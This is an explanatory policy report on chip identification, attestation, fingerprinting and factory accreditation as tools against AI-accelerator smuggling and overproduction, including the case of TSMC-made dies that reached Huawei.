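Nvidia already gives every data-centre GPU a digital certificate during manufacture to identify it, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which relays a report by The Register. With such a certificate, a private key normally stays in the chip and signs messages, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key in the certificate. In SHIELD, by contrast, the server needs a copy of each dielet's secret key.

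Accelerators use their keys for remote attestation, in which a chip sends a signed report about itself to a distant computer. The computer sends the chip a random number. The chip measures its firmware and settings, then signs the measurements together with the random number. The computer checks the signature against the chip's certificate and compares the measurements with versions Nvidia has approved. Passing both checks is evidence that the accelerator is authentic and unaltered. The certificate also identifies the individual chip, so an official can look it up in a registry. A SHIELD dielet has no connection to the main chip's firmware, so it could not show whether the firmware had been altered.

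The private key is also on the die that does the computing, so nobody can peel it off and attach it to an empty box. But Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia didn't design this protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip, so that person might be able to extract the key.

Part of the binding problem remains even if the key is safe. A SHIELD reader works only when it is almost touching the package, so the operator knows which part has responded. An accelerator responds through its server and often over the internet. A dummy server in an approved data centre could forward each challenge to a genuine accelerator in another country and return a valid signature. This is one reason proposals for location checks also measure response time. The signature also covers only the chip that made it and what that chip can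 measure, so it doesn't show that the other seven accelerators on the board are present unless they respond too.

Nvidia will require some data centres abroad to use a checking tool called Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the requirement applies to neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and will support inspections by the Commerce Department. Nvidia also plans physical visits, but hasn't announced penalties for companies that don't comply.

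The customer installs the tool's software on its servers, where it collects readings such as temperature, power use and network delay and sends them to Nvidia. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the tool works with three generations of accelerators, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but provides cryptographic attestation only for the last two. Before the tool's release, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia was still exploring ways to support Hopper.

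The H100 and H200 are both Hopper chips. If CafeF is right that every data-centre GPU has a certificate, both chips have an identity that the tool doesn't fully use. This matters most for the H200, since only licensed units may go to China.

### Fingerprints from 24 H200s

Tee and Happel looked for a way to identify an H200 without relying on its key. A GPU contains many nearly identical processing blocks that work in parallel. Tee and Happel's program makes these blocks race to read a shared counter, and each block adds one after reading it. The program records the order in which the blocks reach the counter over many rounds. That order varies from chip to chip because of small manufacturing differences.

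To compare two fingerprints x and y, they add up the differences between corresponding readings:

d(x, y) = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|

If three blocks read 0, 1 and 2 on one chip and 2, 0 and 1 on another, the distance is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Two runs on the same chip should give a smaller distance than runs on different chips.

The challenge is a number called a seed. It determines which thread (a small stream of instructions) each block enters in the race and how long that thread waits first. A new seed produces a new fingerprint, so a recording of an old fingerprint can't answer a new challenge. Tee and Happel confirmed this on eight GPUs with 16 seeds.

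For the main test, they rented 24 H200s through a cloud service and ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on every chip, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They used eight runs from each set of ten as the registered fingerprints and tried to identify the chip from the other two. The closest registered fingerprint belonged to the right chip 98.8% of the time. Accuracy rose to 100% when they used the better match from a pair of runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%.

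Twenty-four chips are too few to prove that H200s can have unique identifiers, although El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), relaying a report in IEEE Spectrum, presented the experiment as proof. They form only 276 pairs, so if one pair in a million looked alike, the experiment would almost certainly have missed it. At that rate, each chip in a fleet of 880,000 accelerators, the number that American companies may sell to Chinese buyers, would have nearly one lookalike on average. Lookalikes would matter little to an inspector confirming a serial number they already had, but they would hamper a search of the whole fleet to identify an unknown chip.

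All the chips in the test were also registered. The method picks the closest match, so it would match an unregistered H200 with one of the 24, however poor the match. To reject unregistered chips, an inspector would have to set a maximum distance and accept that it would let some of them through and reject some registered ones. Tee and Happel found that runs on the same chip were occasionally far apart, so a strict limit would sometimes reject the right chip.

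The server also can't calculate the correct response to a new seed the way it can with a SHIELD key, so it can only use seeds already tried on that chip. To check each accelerator once a week for five years, an agency would need a new seed for every check. With eight registration runs per seed, as in the experiment, the program would have to run for about 100 minutes on every chip before sale. The agency would also have to keep the unused seeds and responses secret.

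Tee and Happel say they still need to test whether the fingerprints stay stable as chips age, move or change temperature. Ageing is a concern because the tests for recycled chips rely on the changes that wear causes in a circuit. The method would also fail if a holder could simulate the chip well enough to predict its response in time. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that a holder who defeated one might still face another.

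*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) provides some independent support for the idea. It measured how long each processing block on two L40 GPUs took to fetch data from shared on-die memory. The averages were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the patterns across the blocks differed by far more than the measurement noise, and a classifier told the two chips apart every time.

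Part of the difference may come from which blocks Nvidia has switched off, since an L40 uses only 142 of the 144 on its die. There are at most 10,296 ways to choose the two unused blocks, so many chips in a large fleet would have the same two switched off and would have to be told apart by the rest of the pattern.

Researchers have also used "fingerprint" to mean the traces that hardware leaves in an AI model. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* found numerical traces of Blackwell chips in published models. Those traces point to a generation of chips but can't identify an individual accelerator.

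Tee and Happel's method needs no new hardware, so in principle it could cover H200s already in data centres. But they propose registering chips before sale, when the manufacturer knows which chip it is measuring. If an agency took the first reading from a server abroad, it could later confirm that the same chip was responding, but it would need other evidence to establish which H200 it had measured.

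## Accredited factories: the Trusted Foundry model

Registering an accelerator's fingerprint before sale works only if the manufacturer measures the right chip and keeps honest records. The Pentagon has had similar worries about its custom chips since the early 2000s, and it responded by checking the factories. To certify a manufacturer, officials examine its staff, premises and procedures, then accept what it makes for as long as the certificate is valid. Product inspection differs in that a laboratory examines the chips themselves.

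Certification can cover millions of chips without anyone opening a package. It also offers some protection against changes that a laboratory would struggle to find, such as a few extra transistors among billions. But it helps only buyers who know their chips came from the certified factory, so the Pentagon's scheme also covers how chips pass between companies.

### From one contract to 64 suppliers

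In 2003, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure trustworthy chips for weapons, intelligence and communications, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The Pentagon and the National Security Agency started the Trusted Foundry Program in 2004 by awarding a contract to IBM, then the only American company that could make the advanced chips they needed.

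In 2006 the Pentagon opened the programme to companies with older manufacturing processes. One of its agencies, the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), accredits them. Mak (2015), in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, testimony to Congress by a GAO director, explained that accreditation assesses the integrity of a supplier's people and processes. The company needs a security clearance for its site and for staff. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* lists four things that a trusted source must do:

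- keep an assured chain of custody for its chips, whether or not they are classified;
- make sure there is no reasonable threat to supply;
- prevent tampering and accidental changes; and
- protect the chips from anyone trying to copy them, learn what they do or find their weaknesses.

The strictest level is Category 1A. Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons laboratory, received it for a factory line that makes radiation-resistant chips.

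### How custody passes between companies

DMEA accredits each site for particular services, including design, mask making (masks are the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of a chip), wafer fabrication, packaging and testing. It also accredits brokers and aggregators, which arrange work between customers and factories. These brokers need DMEA's approval, unlike the independent distributors that sell old stock.

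A military chip could have passed through three sites in Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2017):

1. General Dynamics designs the circuit in Bloomington, Minnesota.
2. GlobalFoundries makes the masks and the wafers in Essex Junction, Vermont.
3. The chipmaker e2v packages and tests the dies in Milpitas, California.

Every handover is between two accredited sites, so the custody record lists no unaccredited ones. If GlobalFoundries had sent the wafers to an unaccredited packaging plant, its own accreditation would still have been valid, but it would have been weak evidence that the finished chips were genuine, because someone at the plant could have swapped the dies.

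The programme also helps small customers get access to factories. DMEA's Trusted Access Program Office arranges shared wafer runs, in which several customers put their designs on one wafer and split the cost. The office negotiates guaranteed access for the government's small orders.

### What the programme covers

The Pentagon requires accredited suppliers only for chips designed, made or tailored for a specific military use, and only in certain systems. The memory chips in L-3's cockpit displays were standard products, so this rule wouldn't have kept the fakes out. The policy also binds Pentagon offices rather than contractors. Each programme office has to make sure its contracts include the requirement, according to a presentation by NDIA (2023), a defence industry association.

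Most military chips therefore come from outside the programme. At Congress's request, the Air Force's chief scientist assembled 27 experts, who found that the "vast majority" of the Pentagon's chip purchases don't use the trusted supply chain, and that even some custom chips don't (Coleman, 2023, *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*).

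The number of suppliers overstates the programme's reach. DMEA had accredited 64 by August 2014, but only 16 of them, including IBM, could fabricate chips. Industry officials told GAO that customers made little use of the others because those suppliers didn't have IBM's technology.

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres, and a smaller number roughly means more transistors in the same area. Sandia's accredited process is 350 nanometres, which is adequate for some weapons but very old by commercial standards. In 2015 GAO still counted anything at 90 nanometres or below as leading edge, although Intel was already selling 14-nanometre processors. If the Pentagon had tried to build its own AI chips around 2018, its security rules would have limited it to 90 nanometres, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors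 for the Department of Defense* (2024).

In March 2023 DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre process, and Coleman's panel found no plan to accredit anything more advanced. By then TSMC was making the H100 on a 4-nanometre process.

### IBM leaves the business

In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company based in the United States. IBM completed the transfer in July 2015. Coleman notes that IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business, a sign of how unprofitable it had become.

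IBM had been the Pentagon's only trusted source of leading-edge chips for more than a decade. According to the Potomac Institute, it had recently agreed to a follow-on contract that one-year options could extend until 2023. The institute also found that the Pentagon had no plan in case it lost access. GAO looked at other accredited suppliers, other American factories and factories abroad, and concluded that none could replace IBM in the near term.

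In February 2005 the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's panel of outside advisers, had criticised the department for dealing with chip supply problems only as they arose. The Pentagon later wrote a strategy for keeping out malicious circuits and protecting secrets, but GAO found that it didn't address the risk of relying on one company. Security measures such as clearances and guards can't keep a factory open if its owner is losing money. The DNA ink programme also depended on a single approved vendor, which left the business.

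GlobalFoundries kept supplying the Pentagon, a better immediate outcome than many had feared. In September 2023 it won a ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion, though the first award was only $17.3 million, as I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract* (2023) reported. It now has accredited factories in Malta, New York, and in Burlington, Vermont, according to GlobalFoundries' *From Fab to the Field*.

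The larger loss came in 2018, when GlobalFoundries put its 7-nanometre process on hold and stopped competing at the leading edge. The Pentagon still had a trusted supplier, but that supplier was falling further behind the factories making the best commercial chips. A white paper by a working group on trusted chips, cited by Semiconductor Engineering, had already warned before the decision that the lack of accredited advanced factories could cause a crisis for the Pentagon.

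### Checking the factory's data instead

The Pentagon's other approach, which it calls microelectronics quantifiable assurance, is to use ordinary commercial factories and check the records they already keep. Coleman described the Trusted Foundry model as "based on trusting humans" and the newer approach as "based on trusting data".

An advanced factory measures its wafers throughout production to catch faults. Evaluators can use the same data to look for signs of interference. If a batch of wafers sat between two machines for six hours longer than usual, someone may have had a chance to tamper with it. Evaluators can also check whether the factory treated one customer's batch differently or made more dies than the customer ordered. At the design stage, they can use layout methods that prevent or reveal hidden circuits.

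The approach began with a chip for military GPS receivers that needed technology no accredited factory offered. The Pentagon's acquisition office refused requests for an exemption. The programme's managers then drew up their own protections for using a commercial factory, which the office approved as a pilot. The managers also removed military technical data from the design, so that the chip would gain its military features only after manufacture. The State Department agreed that the chip, as manufactured, didn't fall under the strict export rules for weapons. Getting permission to use a commercial factory took more than two years.

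Coleman's panel disliked the name "quantifiable assurance" because nobody can measure assurance, though evaluators can weigh evidence for it. *Quantifiable Assurance* (Ahmed, Bepary and colleagues, 2022), which proposes ways to estimate a chip design's security before manufacture, describes part of the difficulty. A circuit block can become more or less secure once it is part of a larger chip, so adding up scores for individual blocks doesn't give a score for the chip. For example, an attacker might learn a block's secret key by measuring its power use, but this could be harder if other blocks share its power supply.

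The panel also questioned whether the Pentagon had been protecting the right stages. Its ratings for custom chips made with the most advanced processes were:

| Stage | Risk that someone alters the chip | Risk that secrets leak |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | Depends on the weapons programme |
| Design verification | Medium to high | Depends on the weapons programme |
| Masks | Medium to low | Low |
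| Wafer fabrication | Medium to low | Low |
| Packaging | High | Medium to high |
| Testing | High | Medium to high |
| Configuration and programming | High | Depends on the weapons programme |

Wafer fabrication gets a low rating because altering an advanced process undetected would be extremely difficult. The panel said the Pentagon had concentrated on masks and wafers, where the risk was lowest, and done little about the more vulnerable stages. The ratings are expert judgements rather than counts of attacks, and some of the experts came from the chip industry, which has an interest in playing down risks in its factories. Still, the panel's reasoning fits the counterfeit trade, where most of the known tampering happened after the wafer left the factory.

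The panel also disagreed with DMEA's description of the programme as assuring both integrity and confidentiality. It concluded that accreditation mainly protects secrets, and that the programme assumes, without verifying, that good commercial practice keeps the chips free of tampering. Staff with clearances are probably less likely to sabotage a chip, but their clearances aren't evidence that nobody sabotaged it.

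### Three test designs

The Pentagon tried the data approach on three chips in a programme called Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP). BAE designed a spacecraft processor and a chip that combined analogue and digital circuits, and Raytheon designed a digital transceiver. Intel made two of the chips and GlobalFoundries made one. Design began in November 2021, and the factories finished the wafers in May 2023.

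Both design teams and both factories handed over the data the government asked for. Companies already collected all of it except the chip's country of origin. Reviewers found inconsistencies, gaps and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data.

It also showed why expanding the method would be hard. Each company used its own formats, and reviewers had to search very large amounts of data with few automated tools. Some software suppliers required confidentiality agreements before anyone could see their tools' output. Licensing disputes caused a worse problem in the GPS programme. They left important circuit blocks out of the files the programme received, which limited the government's ability to rebuild and independently check the design.

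The trial covered only the lowest of three assurance levels and left out packaging, one of the stages the panel rated high risk. The review of the manufacturing data was still under way when Coleman reported in August 2023. The pilot programmes had fewer than four full-time staff. A year later the National Academies found that the Pentagon was three years late in setting the new security standards that the law required for its chip supply.

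The panel wanted to combine the two approaches. A weapons programme would start with an ordinary commercial process and add only the protections it needed, such as data checks against tampering or staff with security clearances to protect classified designs. The panel called each set of extra steps an "overlay". It also wanted independent assessors to work alongside the suppliers, as they already did in the Trusted Foundry Program.

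### Secure Enclave

The largest overlay now in development is Secure Enclave, a programme to make advanced military chips in Intel's commercial factories. Intel (2024) announced in September that it would receive up to $3 billion for the work from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. According to Tom's Hardware, the Pentagon had agreed to contribute $2.5 billion but withdrew. Tom's Hardware also described a separate military cleanroom as almost impossible to afford. Congress then required the money to come from the CHIPS Act, which reduced Intel's commercial grant.

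Intel manages the programme with the Air Force. *Intel Secure Enclave*, an article by Gleason, the head of Intel's government business, describes it as a "protected overlay" that covers design, fabrication and advanced packaging. These include two of the stages that Coleman's panel thought the Pentagon had neglected, but Intel doesn't explain how the protections work.

In July 2026 Intel (2026) announced the end of RAMP-C, a related programme that had helped defence and commercial customers design chips for 18A, Intel's most advanced process at the time. Defence contractors had tested early prototypes, and Intel said they could now move to Secure Enclave for production. The announcement gave no figure for chips already made through Secure Enclave.

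Secure Enclave hasn't replaced accreditation. In 2026 DMEA's website still listed the requirement to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers, and accrediting them was still one of DMEA's strategic goals. IBM has returned to the programme in a different role, with DMEA accreditation to provide security services for an unnamed American maker of advanced chips.

Officials in Washington argued about whether to rely so heavily on Intel, and the IBM sale gives them reason to worry. Intel's manufacturing division lost $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and took in only $293 million from outside customers, according to Tom's Hardware. A contract can require Intel to guard the Pentagon's chips, but Intel still needs enough commercial customers to fund new factories. Few other chipmakers are eager to take on defence work. Fortune (2024) reported that companies in the Trusted Foundry Program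 often struggle to meet the Pentagon's requirements or to earn a return on its orders.

### Accrediting the factories that make accelerators

AI chips suit accreditation better than military chips in some ways. TSMC makes the processor dies for Nvidia's main accelerators, three companies supply nearly all of the stacked memory, and only a few plants can package the dies and memory together. An accreditor could visit every important site several times a year, which would be far less work than inspecting every data centre that uses the chips.

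These factories are also highly automated, which suits data checks. Coleman's panel thought that relying on cleared staff would be expensive and add little at such sites. It had seen estimates of between $200 million and $5 billion for adding protections for classified work to a commercial process, and considered them not credible without further analysis. But even these figures show how much volume matters:

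| Chips sharing the cost | Cost per chip at $200 million | Cost per chip at $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (a small military order) | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| 5 million (assumed accelerator output) | $40 | $1,000 |

Even $1,000 would be a small part of an accelerator's price.

The main obstacle is that most of these sites are outside the United States. DMEA's model relies on American security clearances, which the US government can't simply extend to a workforce in Taiwan. TSMC would also have to share data that it guards closely, and it might refuse to slow a production line that serves many other customers. Intel, the American alternative, isn't ready to take over. Nvidia bought about $5 billion of Intel shares in December 2025, but their agreement doesn't commit Nvidia to making any chips in Intel's factories.

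A government could address some of these problems by setting standards for the factory's data without requiring clearances. Coleman's panel thought standard overlays could give the Pentagon access to factories in allied places such as Taiwan, Japan and Europe. Export law would give the United States leverage, as it would with marking. If Nvidia could get export licences only for chips from accredited factories, it would ask TSMC to get accredited, and it is one of TSMC's most important customers. Taiwan's government would still have to allow foreign assessors in, or appoint its own.

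However, the small number of factories makes accreditation harder to enforce. If assessors found serious faults at TSMC, withdrawing its certificate would stop most of the world's supply of advanced accelerators. TSMC would know that no government wanted that, so the accreditor would need smaller penalties, such as fines, extra inspections or a hold on particular batches.

The criteria would also have to change. DMEA's rules aim to protect secrets and prevent tampering, which the factory's customer also wants. A chip registry requires the factory to report every accelerator and give each one the right identifier, even when a customer would prefer some to go unrecorded. Testing and configuration would need particular attention, because a manufacturer can write identifiers and keys into chips at those stages. Coleman's panel rated both as high risk, so a programme that checked only TSMC's wafer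 lines would miss some of the most useful stages to check.

Like a complete paper trail, accreditation does little about diversion, which usually begins after the chips have left the factory.

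## Overproduced and cloned dies, and unregistered AI chips

An accredited factory could still make more dies than it reports. A laboratory that examined one of the extra dies would find nothing wrong with it, and a chip registry would have no record of it. The factory's books might reveal the extra dies, and engineers have designed locks to make them useless. But two to three million AI dies made by TSMC reached the Chinese company Huawei because TSMC had made them for a customer that wasn't the real buyer, not because it had made more than it reported.

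### The same masks and the same line

An overproduced die comes from the same masks and production line as the authorised dies, and sometimes from the same wafer, so it would match a golden sample in every laboratory test. The factory might have skipped some tests on the extra dies to save money, so slightly more of them might fail early, but an early failure doesn't prove overproduction.

How closely a clone resembles the original depends partly on whether the copier had the layout files and access to the same manufacturing process. With both, a copier could make a die almost as hard to detect as an overproduced one. A copier who had worked out the circuit from a finished chip would have to draw a new layout, and a different factory would have to adapt the design to its own process. These differences can affect the pattern of values in a chip's SRAM when it powers on. *A Non-invasive Technique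 to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* notes that engineers have described six layouts for the most common type of memory cell, and that factories may have different rules for printing mirrored shapes. The pattern might therefore help to detect a clone, although the paper's experiment used only chips from major manufacturers.

Overproduced and cloned accelerators look much like genuine ones that somebody forgot to register. An inspector who finds an unlisted H100 can't tell from the silicon whether the factory made it secretly, a clerk made a mistake, or the chip is older than the registry. An overproduced H100 would probably lack Nvidia's digital certificate, but a holder who only wanted its computing power could avoid connecting it to a tool that checks for one.

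Overproduction is poorly documented. By most estimates, recycled chips make up more than 80% of known counterfeits, which leaves less than 20% for overproduction, cloning and everything else combined. But investigators would probably need an insider or the factory's own records to confirm a case of overproduction, so the lack of good figures is only weak evidence that it is rare.

### How a false yield hides 30,000 dies

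A factory doesn't need secret wafers to overproduce. It can report some of its good dies as failures. Every wafer has defects, and the yield is the share of its dies that work. Suppose a customer orders 10,000 wafers with 60 dies each, about the number that fit if the dies are as large as the H100's. The true yield is 70%, but the factory reports 65%:

hidden dies = 10,000 × 60 × (0.70 − 0.65) = 30,000

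The factory delivers 390,000 good dies, keeps another 30,000 and reports that 210,000 failed. The hidden dies would be enough for 3,750 servers with eight accelerators each.

The customer might not notice, because a yield of 65% is believable. As Epoch AI explains in its analysis of Huawei's chips, yield falls exponentially as dies get larger. A simple version of the relationship is

Y = e^(−A × D)

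where Y is the yield, A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. For a die of 8.1 square centimetres, a 70% yield corresponds to about 31 defects on a standard wafer and a 65% yield to about 37. The factory therefore has to explain only six more defects per wafer, which could easily result from a machine that needs cleaning.

Outsiders know even less about yields. SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, makes dies for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, put SMIC's yield on these dies at about 20%, while the Financial Times reported 40%. An analyst at the bank Mizuho estimated 30%, according to Wccftech's *Mizuho*. CSIS calculated that SMIC could start four million Ascend dies a month if it used all its planned 7-nanometre capacity for them. At that volume,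 a 40% yield would produce 800,000 more working dies a month than a 20% yield.

CSIS suggested that the Financial Times's sources may have counted dies that only partly worked. Chipmakers design large dies with spare circuits and can switch off a faulty section by blowing electrical fuses, so a die with faults may still be usable. A dishonest factory can therefore record sound dies as partly faulty, which is easier to defend than recording them as dead.

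### Records that could expose the extra dies

An auditor would have several records to compare with the factory's reported output.

| Record | What it could expose | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | Wafers that the customer didn't order | Good dies from ordered wafers that the factory reports as failures |
| Masks | A duplicate set, or more use than the order requires | The same false failures |
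| Test logs | Dies that passed but appear in the reports as failures | Altered logs, or tests on an unlisted machine |
| Packaging materials | More package bases and wiring slabs than the reported output needs | Dies that the factory stores or ships without packaging |
| High-bandwidth memory | More memory stacks than the reported output needs | Accelerators that use another type of memory |

In the yield example, the wafer and mask records would be accurate. The test logs are more useful, especially if the testing machines send results straight to the auditor before the factory can edit them.

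High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator's processor, is a particularly good check because other companies make it. An H100 uses five working stacks, so 30,000 extra accelerators would need 150,000 stacks, which should appear in the memory makers' sales records. But buyers can disguise these purchases. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reported that Chinese buyers obtained HBM attached to chips that didn't work. Accelerators can also use other memory. Epoch AI estimates that half of the 1.5 million accelerators Huawei will produce in 2026 will be a model that probably doesn't use HBM.

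An auditor can also check the failed dies. In the example, the factory claims 210,000 failures but has only 180,000 dead dies. If it leaves the 30,000 good dies in the pile until the auditor has gone, one in seven dies in the pile will work, and retesting 20 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. If it has already removed the good dies, the pile will be 30,000 short, unless the factory has added dead dies from another order. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, a report on how countries could use secure AI chips to verify agreements, suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Someone could count and retest them there first.

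Sampling finished products would be much less useful. Aarne and Petrie also propose thorough tests on about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised, these tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, but they could not catch a die that the factory had left out of its reported output.

### Locks that keep the factory out

Engineers have designed three methods to make extra dies useless. All three assume that the design owner is honest but the factory may not be. The factory has most or all of the layout files and can make as many wafers as it likes.

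Hardware metering, in its active form, locks every die until the design owner issues an activation key:

1. The design owner adds circuits that stop the chip from working properly without the right key.
2. The factory makes the die, which produces an identifier from its own manufacturing variations.
3. The factory sends the identifier to the design owner.
4. The owner uses a secret to calculate a key for that die, records the die and sends the key back.
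5. The factory stores the key in the chip, which then works.

In the yield example, the factory would ask for 390,000 keys and be left with 30,000 good dies it couldn't use. To break the lock, it could buy an activated chip and compare the chip's results with what the layout predicts for different keys, ruling out the keys that give wrong answers. Researchers have defeated many early locks with software that does this efficiently. Some newer locks resist the search, but only because a wrong key spoils very few results. Such a lock might protect an accelerator poorly, since AI calculations can often tolerate a few errors.

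The factory could also change the masks to remove the lock. These dies would differ from the authorised ones, so a laboratory could in principle tell them apart. A simpler trick is to get keys for good dies and then claim that the packaging plant ruined some of them.

Secure split test makes it harder to lie about failures by hiding the test results from the factory. It works roughly like this:

1. Each die creates a random number, which the factory sends to the design owner.
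2. The owner returns a key that lets the factory run the tests but not read the results, because a circuit on the die scrambles them.
3. The factory sends the scrambled results to the owner, who can unscramble them.
4. The owner tells the factory which dies to package.
5. The packaging plant repeats the process, and the owner sends a final key for each chip that passes.

The owner would now count 420,000 good dies in the example without relying on the factory's figure. A dishonest factory could still leave whole wafers out of the process, so someone would need to count the wafers going in. The factory could also try to identify good dies another way, such as by measuring how much power they use, but it would still have to break the lock. The factory legitimately needs some of the hidden information, because it uses test failures to find faults in its machines. The more results the owner shares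 for this purpose, the more the factory learns about which dies are good.

The SRAM paper points out that metering and split test both change the normal production process and require a lot of communication between the factory and the design owner. Split test requires more, with several messages for each of 600,000 dies. Both methods also take up space on the die, and a fingerprint that changes with temperature could keep a good chip locked unless the chip has extra circuits to correct errors.

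In split manufacturing, an advanced factory makes the transistors and the finest wiring, and a second, trusted factory adds the upper layers of wiring. The advanced factory never gets the full design, so any extra wafers it makes are unfinished. But it may be able to guess the missing connections, because design software usually places connected circuits close together. It could also buy a finished chip and trace the upper wiring, which is coarser and easier to photograph than the layers below. The second factory could still keep some good dies for itself, so the owner has to trust it.

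Moving half-finished wafers to a second factory also damages some dies. If the second factory damaged 5% of the good dies in the yield example, the customer would lose 21,000, most of the 30,000 the method is meant to protect. Few companies could process TSMC's most advanced wafers anyway. Accelerator production is already split in a milder way, since the processor die is of little use until a packaging plant connects it to memory. A government could assign packaging to a separate company and compare that company's records with the chip factory's, without changing the chip's design.

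According to the paper, split manufacturing is unsuitable for cheap memory chips. Cost is a weaker objection for an expensive accelerator. Who issues the activation keys matters more. A design owner that issues them can activate as many unregistered accelerators as it likes, so a regulator would have to issue the keys itself or receive a record of each key.

### The dies that reached Huawei

Huawei's Ascend is China's main alternative to Nvidia's accelerators. Huawei planned to have TSMC make a 7-nanometre version in 2020, but US restrictions cut it off from TSMC that year. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, news emerged in October 2024 that the Canadian research firm TechInsights had taken apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. Earlier reports had named SMIC as the manufacturer.

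The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* reported that Sophgo wasn't on the US list that restricted Huawei. TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments and stopped supplying Sophgo. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reported that Sophgo denied any links with Huawei. But CSIS describes the customers as Huawei shell companies, and an unnamed Taiwanese official told the New York Times that the chips had ended up with Huawei.

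Estimates of the number of dies vary. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, gave one in *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*, an April 2025 Reuters report published in the South China Morning Post. IFP's *The H20 Problem* includes a broader count.

| Source | Dies | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, citing government officials | More than 2 million | Ascend 910B dies that TSMC made and Huawei now has |
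| Heim | Nearly 3 million | Chips that matched Sophgo's design and probably went to Huawei |
| Patel and colleagues | More than 2.9 million | Ascend dies that Huawei received from TSMC |
| IFP | More than 3 million | Dies that TSMC made for Chinese companies' AI work, only some of which broke US rules |

The CSIS figure is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the next two. None of the three is TSMC's own count, which should be exact. Memory purchases offer a rough check. Patel and colleagues say China bought 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C accelerators. Each 910C has two dies, so 2.9 million dies would be enough for about 1.45 million accelerators. These totals are close, but they don't rule out the lower figure, because Huawei also needed memory for the dies it was getting from SMIC.

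CSIS's sources said that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, and that each of those had about 60% of an H100's performance when running AI models, not training them. If Huawei used all the TSMC dies in 910Cs, 2 million dies would give it the equivalent of about 450,000 H100s for running models, and 2.9 million would give it about 650,000. Either way, a false customer obtained at least 65 times as many dies as would be hidden by the false yield in the earlier example.

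The dies TSMC made for Sophgo could have appeared in a chip registry in the right number but under the wrong owner. Nobody has suggested that TSMC miscounted them, and an auditor who compared its wafer starts, masks and test logs with Sophgo's orders would presumably have found that they agreed. Activation keys wouldn't have helped either, because the customer would have issued them. The dies also weren't counterfeit under the Pentagon's definition, since the company behind the design seems to have wanted them made.

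The orders offered better clues. At about 80 dies per wafer, 2 million dies would need at least 25,000 wafers, even if every die worked. TSMC could have asked what Sophgo planned to build with so many dies and who would buy the products. The design also closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei, so comparing it with the old design files might have alerted TSMC. US rules already required TSMC to have a licence to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China, even one with no links to Huawei.

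The teardown exposed the scheme by identifying TSMC as the maker. But taking apart a few accelerators couldn't show how many others had TSMC dies, and by then Huawei had stockpiled dies that it was still using in 2025. A registry that listed only finished accelerators would have missed the stored dies, so a registry would need to start with the wafer.

Sources told Reuters that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle a Commerce Department investigation, because the rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the illegal sales. Cao (2025), in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, noted that it was unclear how or when the matter would be resolved.

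In January 2025 the United States introduced the Foundry Rule, which uses a list of approved companies to control who can order advanced chips. CSIS thought this would probably stop shell companies from ordering AI chips for Huawei, but warned that an approved designer might be tempted to do so. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei was still using shell companies in 2025 to get network switches and ordinary processors from TSMC, but they don't say this about its accelerators.

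### Could anyone make advanced chips in secret?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. A narrow supply chain doesn't rule out secret production of advanced chips. If regulators could monitor every known factory able to make them, they would still have to worry about factories they didn't know existed.

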